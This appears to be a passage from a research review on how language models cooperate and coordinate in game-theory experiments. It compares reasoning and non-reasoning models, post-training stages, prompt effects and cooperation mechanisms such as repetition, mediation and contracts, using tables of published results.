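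Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models more ways to protect cooperation. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent got 20 tokens, joined one of two institutions, and then decided how many tokens to contribute to its pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it among that institution's members. In the sanctioning institution, members could then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed their initial 20 tokens, and 40 if nobody contributed.

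| Model | Average contribution | Payoff per round | Chose the sanctioning institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 48% |
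| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28% |

All four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than any of the reasoning models. People in the experiment that inspired this one averaged 18.3 tokens, almost the same as Llama. o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases, while none of the four models without built-in reasoning ever contributed that little.

In the three o3-mini rows, which compare one model with itself, contributions instead rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Payoffs fell, although higher contributions should have raised them. With those contributions and no punishment, the agents would have earned about 45.6, 46.6 and 47.5 tokens a round. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged, but a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. To account for the missing tokens, each agent must have spent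 about half a token a round on punishment at low effort and more than two and a half at high effort.

When o3-mini reasoned longer, it gave more and punished much more, and the punishment wiped out the gains. This doesn't fit easily with the simple idea that reasoning makes models withdraw from costly efforts to help the group. The evidence is thin, though, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at high reasoning effort, in which contributions swung up and down, and at the two lower settings the agents mostly stuck to a fixed contribution of around 10 tokens.

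All the agents had to justify their decisions in writing, so even the models without built-in reasoning did some reasoning. Their justifications weren't always better than those of the reasoning models. Llama wrote that a full contribution would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This argument is at best incomplete, because with all seven agents in one institution, a contribution of 20 tokens returns fewer than 5 to the contributor. It works only if other members make up the difference with rewards, which Llama also mentioned as a possibility. o1-mini described its own position more accurately, writing that nobody could punish it in the institution without sanctions and that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama's group still earned more than o1-mini's, partly because of Llama's flawed argument.

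*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* tests groups of models with a public good that pays nothing until the group has invested enough. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B tended to free-ride and never got past the first stage, while groups of Llama3-8B reached the stage at which contributing became profitable. The experimenters treat Qwen as the better reasoner, but neither is a reasoning model in the sense used here. Because the experiment compares only one model from each of two developers, almost any difference in their training could explain the result.

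Promises to contribute specific amounts raised contributions considerably and made them steadier, while vague slogans helped only a little. A threshold adds a coordination problem to the dilemma, because early contributions are wasted if too few others follow. Specific promises let members check whether the group will reach the threshold. Mixed groups were also more likely to escape the deadlock, so a few members willing to contribute first may be enough to break it.

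### The right calculation for the wrong game

In a repeated dilemma, it is often a mistake to defect just because defecting scores more in a single round. In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), small open models played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against programs that reacted to the models' moves. The instructions stated the number of rounds and told the models to maximize their total score. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0.

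In the third round of one game, Qwen3-8B wrote $p$ for the chance that its opponent would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating was worth $3p$ points and defecting $5p + (1-p)$, or $4p + 1$. Since $4p + 1$ is larger than $3p$ for any $p$, it concluded "choose D" (defect). In round 14, it estimated from the previous rounds that $p$ was about one half, calculated that defecting was worth 3 points and cooperating 1.5, and defected again.

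This reasoning is correct for a single round, but it treats $p$ as fixed, when the opponent's next move depends on what Qwen does now. The more generous of the two generous programs in the experiment always cooperated after the model cooperated. After the model defected, it cooperated only 18% or 36% of the time, depending on the program's own last move. Always cooperating with this program would earn a player 90 points over 30 rounds, while always defecting would earn about 69 on average.

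Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the instructions reminding the models that the choice with the best immediate payoff may not give the highest total. Before this change, Qwen3-8B had cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous programs than with exploitative ones. With the reminder, the difference grew to 80 points, and its cooperation with generous programs stayed high from round to round. The same sentence hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't a reasoning model. Qwen could evidently reason about long-term payoffs but didn't always do so without the reminder.

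Failing to calculate also caused problems. Llama cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated, which invites further exploitation. On average, the three reasoning models adjusted to their partners and the other two models didn't. Groups of five agents showed the same difference. When Jung and colleagues told two of the five to keep cooperating despite occasional betrayals, cooperation among the remaining agents rose by about 9 points if they were reasoning models and fell by about 10 points if they weren't.

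In single-round games with no information about the partner, the reasoning models even cooperated more, in 60% of trials compared with 20%. This result would contradict Li and Shirado's if it were replicated, but each model played only ten such trials.

### Reasoning about a long record

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, show how much the effect of written reasoning depends on what a model has to reason about. They had copies of seven open models play four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They told the agents that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and to aim for a high long-run total. Cooperation is easy to sustain in equilibrium under these conditions. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see.

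When agents reasoned in writing but saw no past rounds, six of the seven models contributed to the public good between 0% and 11% of the time. When they reasoned in writing and also saw the last two rounds, the same six contributed between 44% and 100% of the time. Without a record, an agent can't reward a partner for cooperating or respond to a defection, so it has little reason to expect to gain from cooperating. An agent that sees the last two rounds can do both, for example by playing tit for tat.

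Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, contributed 75% of the time with two rounds of history visible and 4% of the time with 80. In a trust game, replacing 78 of the 80 rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation restored much of the cooperation, so the decline came from the history's content rather than its length.

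Liu and colleagues then had the models answer without writing any reasoning, and cooperation generally held up better. The most extreme difference was in one game where Llama-3.3-70B, shown 80 past rounds, always cooperated without reasoning but cooperated only 6.9% of the time with it. In the other three games, the same model cooperated in practically every round while reasoning over records just as long. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that writes out its reasoning spends more of it listing past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

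They also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model probably learned partly to look ahead and partly just to cooperate. It still wrote out its reasoning after training, which shows that reasoning at length is compatible with very high cooperation.

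### Newer models

The two experiments that popularized the view that reasoning models are selfish used models that are now old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 that December, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues finished their simulations in March 2025. Since then, the gap in cooperation between models with and without reasoning has become much harder to find.

Reasoning makes little difference in some recent models because they mostly defect without it. Tewolde and colleagues found that all six models they tested in 2026 always defected in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. A model that learned the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma in training doesn't need to work it out again. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports cooperation rates of 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.5% for its thinking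 version. Across the paper's 25 models, who developed the model explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning ability did.

Varying reasoning effort gives a similar result. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a Gemini model played a prisoner's dilemma with information about how similar the other player was to it, at four settings from no reasoning to high effort. Its pattern of cooperation was much the same at all four, so more reasoning did not make it generally more selfish. The main difference was that the transition between defecting and cooperating was gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort.

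*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison between generations of models. The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, had no extended reasoning, and the newer ones, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, did. Each played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. The older models' average cooperation rates ranged from 43% to 57%. In the last round, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others systematically defected, so they did not shift uniformly towards selfish play. The newer models relied more on the partner's strategy and reputation, and less consistently on the facial expressions they were shown.

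de Melo and colleagues added a game in which cooperating is the dominant action, so that a selfish player and a generous one should both cooperate every time. The newer models nearly always did, and the older ones didn't. Some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have had little to do with its payoffs. The generations also differ in size, training data and safety training, so the improvement can't be credited to reasoning alone.

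The effect of reasoning on a selfish player in a repeated game is easiest to see in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in each round through the ninth, but never in the tenth, much like a level-1 player facing a grim trigger strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round.

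## Are the models that coordinate best also the ones that cooperate least?

If stronger reasoning helped models coordinate but made them cooperate less, the models that coordinate best should tend to cooperate least. Most experiments can't test this because they use only one kind of game or only a few models. Two large experiments from 2026 tested many models on both kinds of game, and neither shows a clear trade-off.

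### Fifteen models in high-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues began with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 ways AI could cause harm. They had GPT-5.1 turn the risks that involve several decision-makers into two-player stories, each structured as a small game. They kept the 1,535 stories that passed an automated check for realism and structure. The stories describe outcomes in words, without numbers. In one, two hospitals each choose between two equally good technical standards, Alpha and Beta, and both lose funding if they choose differently.

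Each of 15 models read a story separately from each player's point of view and recommended an action for that player. A story counts as a success if the two actions together produce the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma both players have to cooperate, and in the stag hunt both have to hunt stag. In pure matching and the battle of the sexes, their choices only have to match. A single defection fails a prisoner's dilemma, so a model that independently cooperated 70% of the time in each role would score only 49%.

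| Model | Pure matching | Battle of the sexes | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 57% | 31% | 9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 91% | 68% | 70% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 57% | 85% | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 40% | 31% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 44% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 45% | 72% | 79% |
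| Qwen3 30B | 50% | 28% | 38% | 13% |
| Average of all 15 | 80% | 47% | 57% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast fit the expected trade-off, since they match well and hardly ever cooperate. GPT-4o also fits it, because it matches poorly but cooperates often. But Claude 4.5 Opus is close to the top in matching and cooperates far more than most models, while Qwen3 30B is poor at both.

Cobben and colleagues don't report correlations between games, so the correlations here are this reference's own calculations from their published scores. Across the 15 models, the correlation between scores in pure matching and the prisoner's dilemma is 0.04, practically zero. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

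The figure also depends heavily on Qwen3 30B. Without that model, the correlation is −0.25. Qwen3 30B's scores may be unreliable, because answers that the researchers' program could not read counted as failures in every game. When only readable answers count, its overall score rises from 33% to 43%. But a correlation of −0.25 among 14 models could easily be chance.

The matching scores also depend on more than reasoning. Many models chose the option listed first, which works when both copies see the options in the same order. In a version that showed the payoffs as numbers, shuffling the options lowered the average matching score by 10.5 points. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, barely better than chance, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost only 3 to 6 points.

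Cobben and colleagues also tested how well 12 of the models could find the Nash equilibria of a game, which allows a comparison closer to the original claim. Models that were better at this tended to match more often (a correlation of 0.35) and to cooperate less often in the prisoner's dilemma (−0.42). Both correlations are in the direction the claim implies, but with only 12 models neither is distinguishable from zero.

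Some of the cooperation may occur because models fail to identify the incentive to defect. Llama 3.2 3B scored 16% at finding equilibria but reached joint cooperation in 77% of the dilemmas. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87% at finding equilibria and reached joint cooperation in 75%, so a model can identify the incentive to defect and still cooperate.

### Why the stag hunt sides with the dilemmas

Coordination does not seem to be a single skill, because a model's stag hunt score follows its prisoner's dilemma score rather than its pure matching score. Its battle of the sexes score does follow its matching score.

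| Game | Correlation with pure matching | Correlation with prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Stag hunt | −0.11 | 0.54 |

Part of the reason is that two players who both hunt hare get no credit, even though they have coordinated, because they have settled on the worse equilibrium. On average, both roles hunted stag in 57% of the stories and both hunted hare in 19%. In the remaining 24%, they made different choices or gave an unreadable answer. Grok 4.1 Fast hunted hare in both roles in about half the stories, so its low score comes more from choosing the safer option than from failing to match.

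Doubt about the partner could also link the two games. A purely selfish player defects in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the partner does, but a player who is willing to cooperate with a cooperator needs some confidence that the partner will cooperate. The same confidence would lead that player to hunt stag.

The stories may also link coordination with cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma about a clinical trial, for example, cooperating means explaining the risks to patients honestly, and defecting means pressuring them to sign. A model that dislikes harming patients has a reason to cooperate even if it gives no weight to the other doctor's payoff. In many stag hunts, the option that is best for both players probably also sounds more public-spirited.

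Some models break the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash reached joint stag hunting in 85% of the stories but joint cooperation in only 18%, which is how a selfish player who trusts the partner would behave. GPT-5.2 reached joint stag hunting in only 31% but joint cooperation in 59%. It made sacrifices in the dilemmas but avoided risks that would benefit both players. This may be because the safe option in a stag hunt looks like the responsible choice when the story is about a possible disaster.

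### The same games without the stories

Cobben and colleagues then removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs, with the options labelled "Action A" and "Action B". They tested 14 of the models this way because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available. The averages for these models changed a great deal.

| Game | With the story | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|
| Pure matching | 79% | 97% |
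| Stag hunt | 59% | 48% |
| Battle of the sexes | 46% | 23% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50% | 3% |

Twelve of the 14 models scored about zero in the bare prisoner's dilemma. The exceptions were GPT-4o at about 29% and Llama 3.3 70B at about 8%. Matching also became nearly perfect in this version, so almost every model coordinated well but rarely or never cooperated.

These results support the claim less strongly than they appear to, because neither required much reasoning. Two copies can match by both choosing Action A, and finding the dominant action in a prisoner's dilemma takes one step. In the battle of the sexes, a harder test of coordination, the models' success rate fell to 23%, less than half of what coin tosses would achieve. Level-k theory predicts this kind of failure when two players reason equally deeply.

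Mixing models helps with that problem. When the researchers combined different models' answers to the stories, success in the battle of the sexes rose by 6 points. But success fell by 8 points in pure matching, 7 in the stag hunt and 13 in the prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperative model now often met a defector.

The bare games also help explain the link between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Without the stories, Claude 4.5 Opus's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 98% to about zero, while its rate of hunting stag rose from 70% to 90%. If it had cooperated because it trusted its partner, both rates should have fallen. The content of the stories is a better explanation, at least for this model.

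### Twenty-five models in 38 games

The second large comparison, which Affonso published in April 2026, covers 38 games and 25 models from seven developers. Most of the games were repeated for ten rounds or more. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that models have become similar in their ability to coordinate and compete but differ widely in their willingness to cooperate.

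The coordination score is a weak basis for the first half of that conclusion. It is the share of rounds in which the players' choices matched, averaged over six games, one of which is matching pennies. In that game, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so good players match half the time. In the stag hunt, the score also counts both players choosing hare the same as both choosing stag.

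These choices keep the scores within a narrow range. Coin tosses would score about 0.5, and players who matched half the time in matching pennies and every time in the other five games would score 0.92. The models' scores, from 0.62 to 0.85, span more than half of that range, so the models may differ more than the figures suggest. The nine most capable models also played only against programs with fixed strategies, such as one that always chooses the same option. Matching such a program requires attention to past rounds, and it is weak evidence of how two strong reasoners would coordinate.

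In Affonso's data, a model's developer predicts its cooperation rate better than its reasoning ability does, but only roughly. Anthropic's models all have rates between 39% and 72%, but OpenAI's range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Grouping the 25 published rates by developer accounts for about 40% of their variance. Seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, so the advantage over random grouping is modest, and Affonso did not test it formally.

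Some of the gaps in cooperation rates between models are inflated because the models faced different partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% of rounds after a defection. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 69% and 5%. But Opus played only against the fixed strategies, and its partner had just cooperated in 72% of these rounds. Haiku also played against other models, and its partner had just cooperated in only 50%. If that figure had been 50% for both, the gap between their overall cooperation rates would have been about 12 percentage points instead of 32. A cooperative player also encourages its partners to cooperate, so the experimenter's choice of partners explains only part of the difference in how often their partners cooperated.

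Cooperation fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend was steady, since OpenAI's newer and larger GPT-5.4 was back at 48.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro was down to 35.7%. Both developers' models became more capable over this period, so it is hard to argue that greater capability consistently raises or lowers cooperation.

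Seven models took part in both experiments, and their results hardly agree.

| Model | Both roles cooperate in single-round stories (Cobben and colleagues) | Cooperation in repeated games (Affonso) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 56% |

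The correlation between the two columns is −0.03. Gemini 3 Pro's results fit a selfish player that looks ahead, since it cooperates when a partner can reward it later and defects when the game has only one round. GPT-5 Mini cooperates in most of the stories but almost never when only points are at stake. A model's cooperation rate in one experiment is therefore a poor predictor of its rate in another, so rankings of models as "cooperative" or "selfish" depend on the test.

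### Is reasoning to blame?

Low cooperation could come from reasoning itself, from training that shapes a model's values, or from prompts that tell the model to maximise its own points. These causes could act together, but they have different remedies. Developers can change training and users can change prompts, but if reasoning is the cause, the problem will recur with every more capable model.

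Experiments that switch reasoning on and off give the most direct evidence about reasoning. They found large drops in cooperation in several older models and much smaller effects in newer ones. Besides the Gemini 2.5 Flash pair already described, Affonso's data contain two more, and the models in each pair played the same games against the same kinds of partner:

| Models | Cooperation without thinking | Cooperation with thinking |
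|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

In all three pairs, the thinking version did better on a set of games that test strategic depth, such as the beauty contest, and it cooperated about as much as the version without thinking or slightly more. The models without thinking could also explain themselves before choosing, so the comparison is between more reasoning and less.

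Models' written reasoning suggests that their goal matters more than how long they reason. Cobben and colleagues used another model to sort 12,255 pieces of reasoning from four models by the considerations they mention. Maximising one's own payoff came up 27 percentage points less often when the outcome was best for the group, and concern for total welfare came up 21 points more often. Claude 4.5 Opus was the most cooperative of the four and wrote about total welfare the most, so some of these gaps probably reflect differences between models.

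*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Eight defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o chose more or less at random. In their written reasoning, all nine models treated maximising their own payoff as an important consideration and rarely mentioned total welfare. This was true even when information about the other player's similarity led a model to cooperate. They cooperated because they had concluded that doing so would increase their own payoff.

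A capable reasoner can work out which action serves its goal, so a selfish goal is enough to explain why it defects in a single round. This leaves open where the goal comes from.

### What training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In *post-training*, they teach it to follow instructions, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers and then rewarding the answers they prefer. If post-training changes how much a model cooperates, versions of that model saved at different stages should behave differently.

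*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three such versions of each of seven open models. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. The table gives averages over four payoff settings, with players able to see the previous 40 rounds. The assurance game is a stag hunt in which players either take a sure payoff or join a project that succeeds only if enough of them join. In the donation game, players can pay to give the others a larger benefit.

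| Game | Before post-training | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Assurance game | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Post-training sharply lowered cooperation in the three dilemmas but had a much smaller effect in the assurance game. This result, which compares versions of the same models, is the closest match to the claimed difference between coordination and cooperation. All the versions wrote a short rationale before choosing, so the addition of written reasoning can't explain the drop in cooperation, although post-training may have improved that reasoning.

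After post-training, the models were more responsive to payoffs as well as less cooperative. Saying that post-training removed a cooperative value would be too simple, because the models' earlier choices in the donation game looked much like random ones. They gave about 54% of the time whether a gift's total benefit was 2.4 times its cost or only 1.1 times. In the public goods game, the loss from contributing one unit was three times as large in the least favourable setting as in the most favourable one. Between those two settings, estimated cooperation fell by about 3 points before post-training and by about 10 points after it.

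In the traveller's dilemma, by contrast, claims moved in the cooperative direction after post-training, rising from about 40% of the possible range to more than 60%. All the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

One small model's tendency to cooperate also seems to have developed before post-training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated which answer the model favoured at each successive layer of its calculations. In the original Llama-3-8B, the tendency to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma reached about 0.99 in the late layers and stayed there. In the version trained to follow instructions, the final layer shifted back towards defecting, so post-training restrained cooperation in this model.

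*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues almost the reverse, that post-training teaches a model to be cooperative as an assistant but doesn't make it sensitive to what happens inside a game, because the points there have no lasting consequences for it. Anthropic's larger models cooperate at high rates, which is consistent with the first claim. The small models in *Coopshift* became less cooperative and more responsive to payoffs, which counts against both claims.

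These results are easier to reconcile if post-training has no fixed effect on cooperation. Developers reward different things and change their methods between versions, which would explain why cooperation fell in one family of models and rose in another. The small model that Liu and colleagues trained for *The Memory Curse* became almost fully cooperative in several games, so training can change cooperation greatly. But nobody outside the developers knows which part of the commercial models' training changed their cooperation.

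### What the prompt asks for

Many experiments tell a model to maximise its own score and then measure how selfish it is. *Coopshift*, for example, instructed its models to aim for a high long-run payoff. Following instructions is one of the main things post-training teaches, so a better-trained model may cooperate less partly because it follows the prompt.

The bare games of Cobben and colleagues show how much the prompt can matter. Claude 4.5 Opus's cooperation went from 98% to about zero between the two versions, even though its training and reasoning setting were the same. Adding numerical payoffs while keeping the story had a smaller effect. The share of outcomes with the highest combined payoff fell by an average of 10.6 points in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Numerical payoffs may lead a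 model to respond as if it were playing a game it should try to win.

Instructions don't always change a model's behavior in the expected direction. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompts stated the payoffs as penalties and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the structure of the game unchanged.

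Cooperation changed a lot with the size of the penalties, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini did the opposite. No sensible theory of what a model values predicts this pattern. Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt, but the Chinese and Arabic versions mistakenly told the models to maximise a reward when the numbers were penalties.

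A goal in the prompt isn't always enough to change behaviour. Yadav and colleagues found that o3 agents withheld free help despite a shared goal. Jung and colleagues added a reminder about long-term payoffs, which worked on a reasoning model but hardly at all on one without built-in reasoning. The effect of a prompt therefore depends on a model's training and on how well the model can work out what the prompt implies.

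### An experiment that could separate the causes

Most existing experiments vary one of the three factors without separating the other two. A cleaner experiment would take one pretrained model and post-train copies of it in different ways, for example by rewarding one for its own score in games and another for the group's total. Each copy would then play with reasoning on and off, and with instructions to maximise its own points, instructions to maximise the pair's total, or no goal in the prompt. *Same Method, Different Task* also proposes training models in games with partly conflicting interests, as the most direct test of its account.

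The prompt that tells the model to maximize the pair's total payoff is the most useful test of reasoning. Cooperating is the dominant action in the prisoner's dilemma for a player with that goal, so a model that reasons well and accepts the goal should cooperate more when it reasons longer. If it cooperated less, something about reasoning itself would be making it more selfish. When the prompt gives no goal, differences between the copies would show what training had taught them to value.

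The same copies should also play pure matching, the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt, with the options in random order so that they can't match by always picking the first. Before each choice, the experimenter could ask each copy how likely its partner is to cooperate or hunt stag. A model that hunts hare because it expects its partner to do the same has a different problem from one that expects its partner to hunt stag and hunts hare anyway. All the copies need to play against the same scripted partners as well as each other, because a model that reciprocates cooperation can look selfish when its partners defect.

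The design should also include stories, but with third parties added or removed independently of the payoffs. A model that cooperates only when defecting would hurt patients or the public is protecting those people, and may give no weight to the other player's points.

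## Can strong reasoners cooperate when the rules of the game change?

Better reasoning can help selfish players cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma only if the game changes so that cooperating is in their interest. An addition that can do this is called a *cooperation mechanism*. The most familiar is repetition, which was enough to get the higher-scoring students at Warwick to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with three other mechanisms in CoopEval, a benchmark that tests language models in social dilemmas with and without each mechanism.

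Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran with and without reasoning and counted as two models. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played the small traveller's dilemma and the trust game described earlier, a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5, and a prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma paid 3 points for defecting alone, 2 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The researchers ran every possible line-up of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

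### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In the repeated game, the same players met every round and could see what everyone had done in the last three rounds. The models were told that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium when that chance is at least 50%.

In the reputation games, players met new partners in every round but could see how each partner had behaved before. Tewolde and colleagues tried a simple version, which showed only the partner's recent games, and a detailed version, which also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The extra detail matters in theory because a defection may have been a justified punishment. Under a rule the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, players start in good standing and lose it only if they defect against a partner who is also in good standing. A player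 can't apply this rule without knowing whom the partner defected against.

With mediation, players could let a third party choose their actions. Each player first proposed a mediator, defined by a public plan for what the mediator would do depending on who delegated to it. The players then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most votes won. Finally, each player either delegated to the winning mediator or chose its own action.

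One good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player's points are then:

| Own choice | Partner delegates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the partner delegates too.

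With contracts, players could agree to transfer points to one another depending on what they did. They proposed contracts and voted on them in the same way, and the winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. Suppose a contract entitles anyone who cooperates to 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each has 2 points. If only one cooperates, that player ends up with 2 points and the defector with 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 points and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does, which makes cooperating the dominant action.

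### Why cooperation becomes possible but not certain

Tewolde and colleagues prove that in any game with an outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium, mediation or contracts let selfish players reach that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition or detailed reputation also allows this if another round is likely enough.

The proof extends the grim trigger. If anyone stops doing their part in the preferred outcome, all players return to the original equilibrium. This threat is credible because no player gains by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. In a repeated game the punishment comes in later rounds, but with mediation it is immediate, because the mediator plays the original equilibrium for everyone who delegated.

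The theorem allows for bad equilibria too, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that universal defection remains one under all four mechanisms. A player whose partner will defect gains nothing by delegating, and a contract has no effect if the partner rejects it. The mechanisms therefore turn a cooperation problem into a coordination problem, as repetition does, and players can still fail to coordinate.

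Some rule changes make cooperation harder than others. A player who cooperates in the first round of a repeated game loses a point if the partner defects, while one who delegates to a sound mediator loses nothing if the partner stays out. In level-k terms, a level-1 player, who expects the partner to choose at random among the three options, delegates because that earns 2 points on average and defecting earns 1.67. Players at every higher level also delegate. On this reasoning, mediation and contracts should work better than repetition and reputation, and in the experiment they did.

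### How much cooperation the mechanisms produced

The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% is universal defection and 100% is full cooperation. The figures for single games follow from the published average payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
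| Reputation, detailed | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, simple | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the four games. Repeating the game worked well with two players and two actions but much less well in the public goods game, where a player has to keep two others cooperating. Contracts were no less effective in the public goods game than in the games with two players and two actions.

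The last column comes from a simulation of users who switch to whichever models earn the most. It starts with equal numbers of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of those that earn more than average. The simulation reuses the payoffs from the earlier games, so no model learns. With no mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was, because a cooperator among defectors earns the least. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the models that failed to cooperate.

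Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt in which each player gets 5 points if both hunt stag. Models averaged 3.67 points without a mechanism, and selection alone raised this to 5. Simple reputation raised the average to 4.96, though it achieved only 32% of the possible gain in the dilemmas. Pressure to earn more therefore helped in the coordination problem whatever the rules, but it helped in the dilemmas only once a mechanism made cooperation an equilibrium.

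### Abler models did better, with or without reasoning

Individual models' scores use the same scale, with 0 for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation.

| Model | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
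| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

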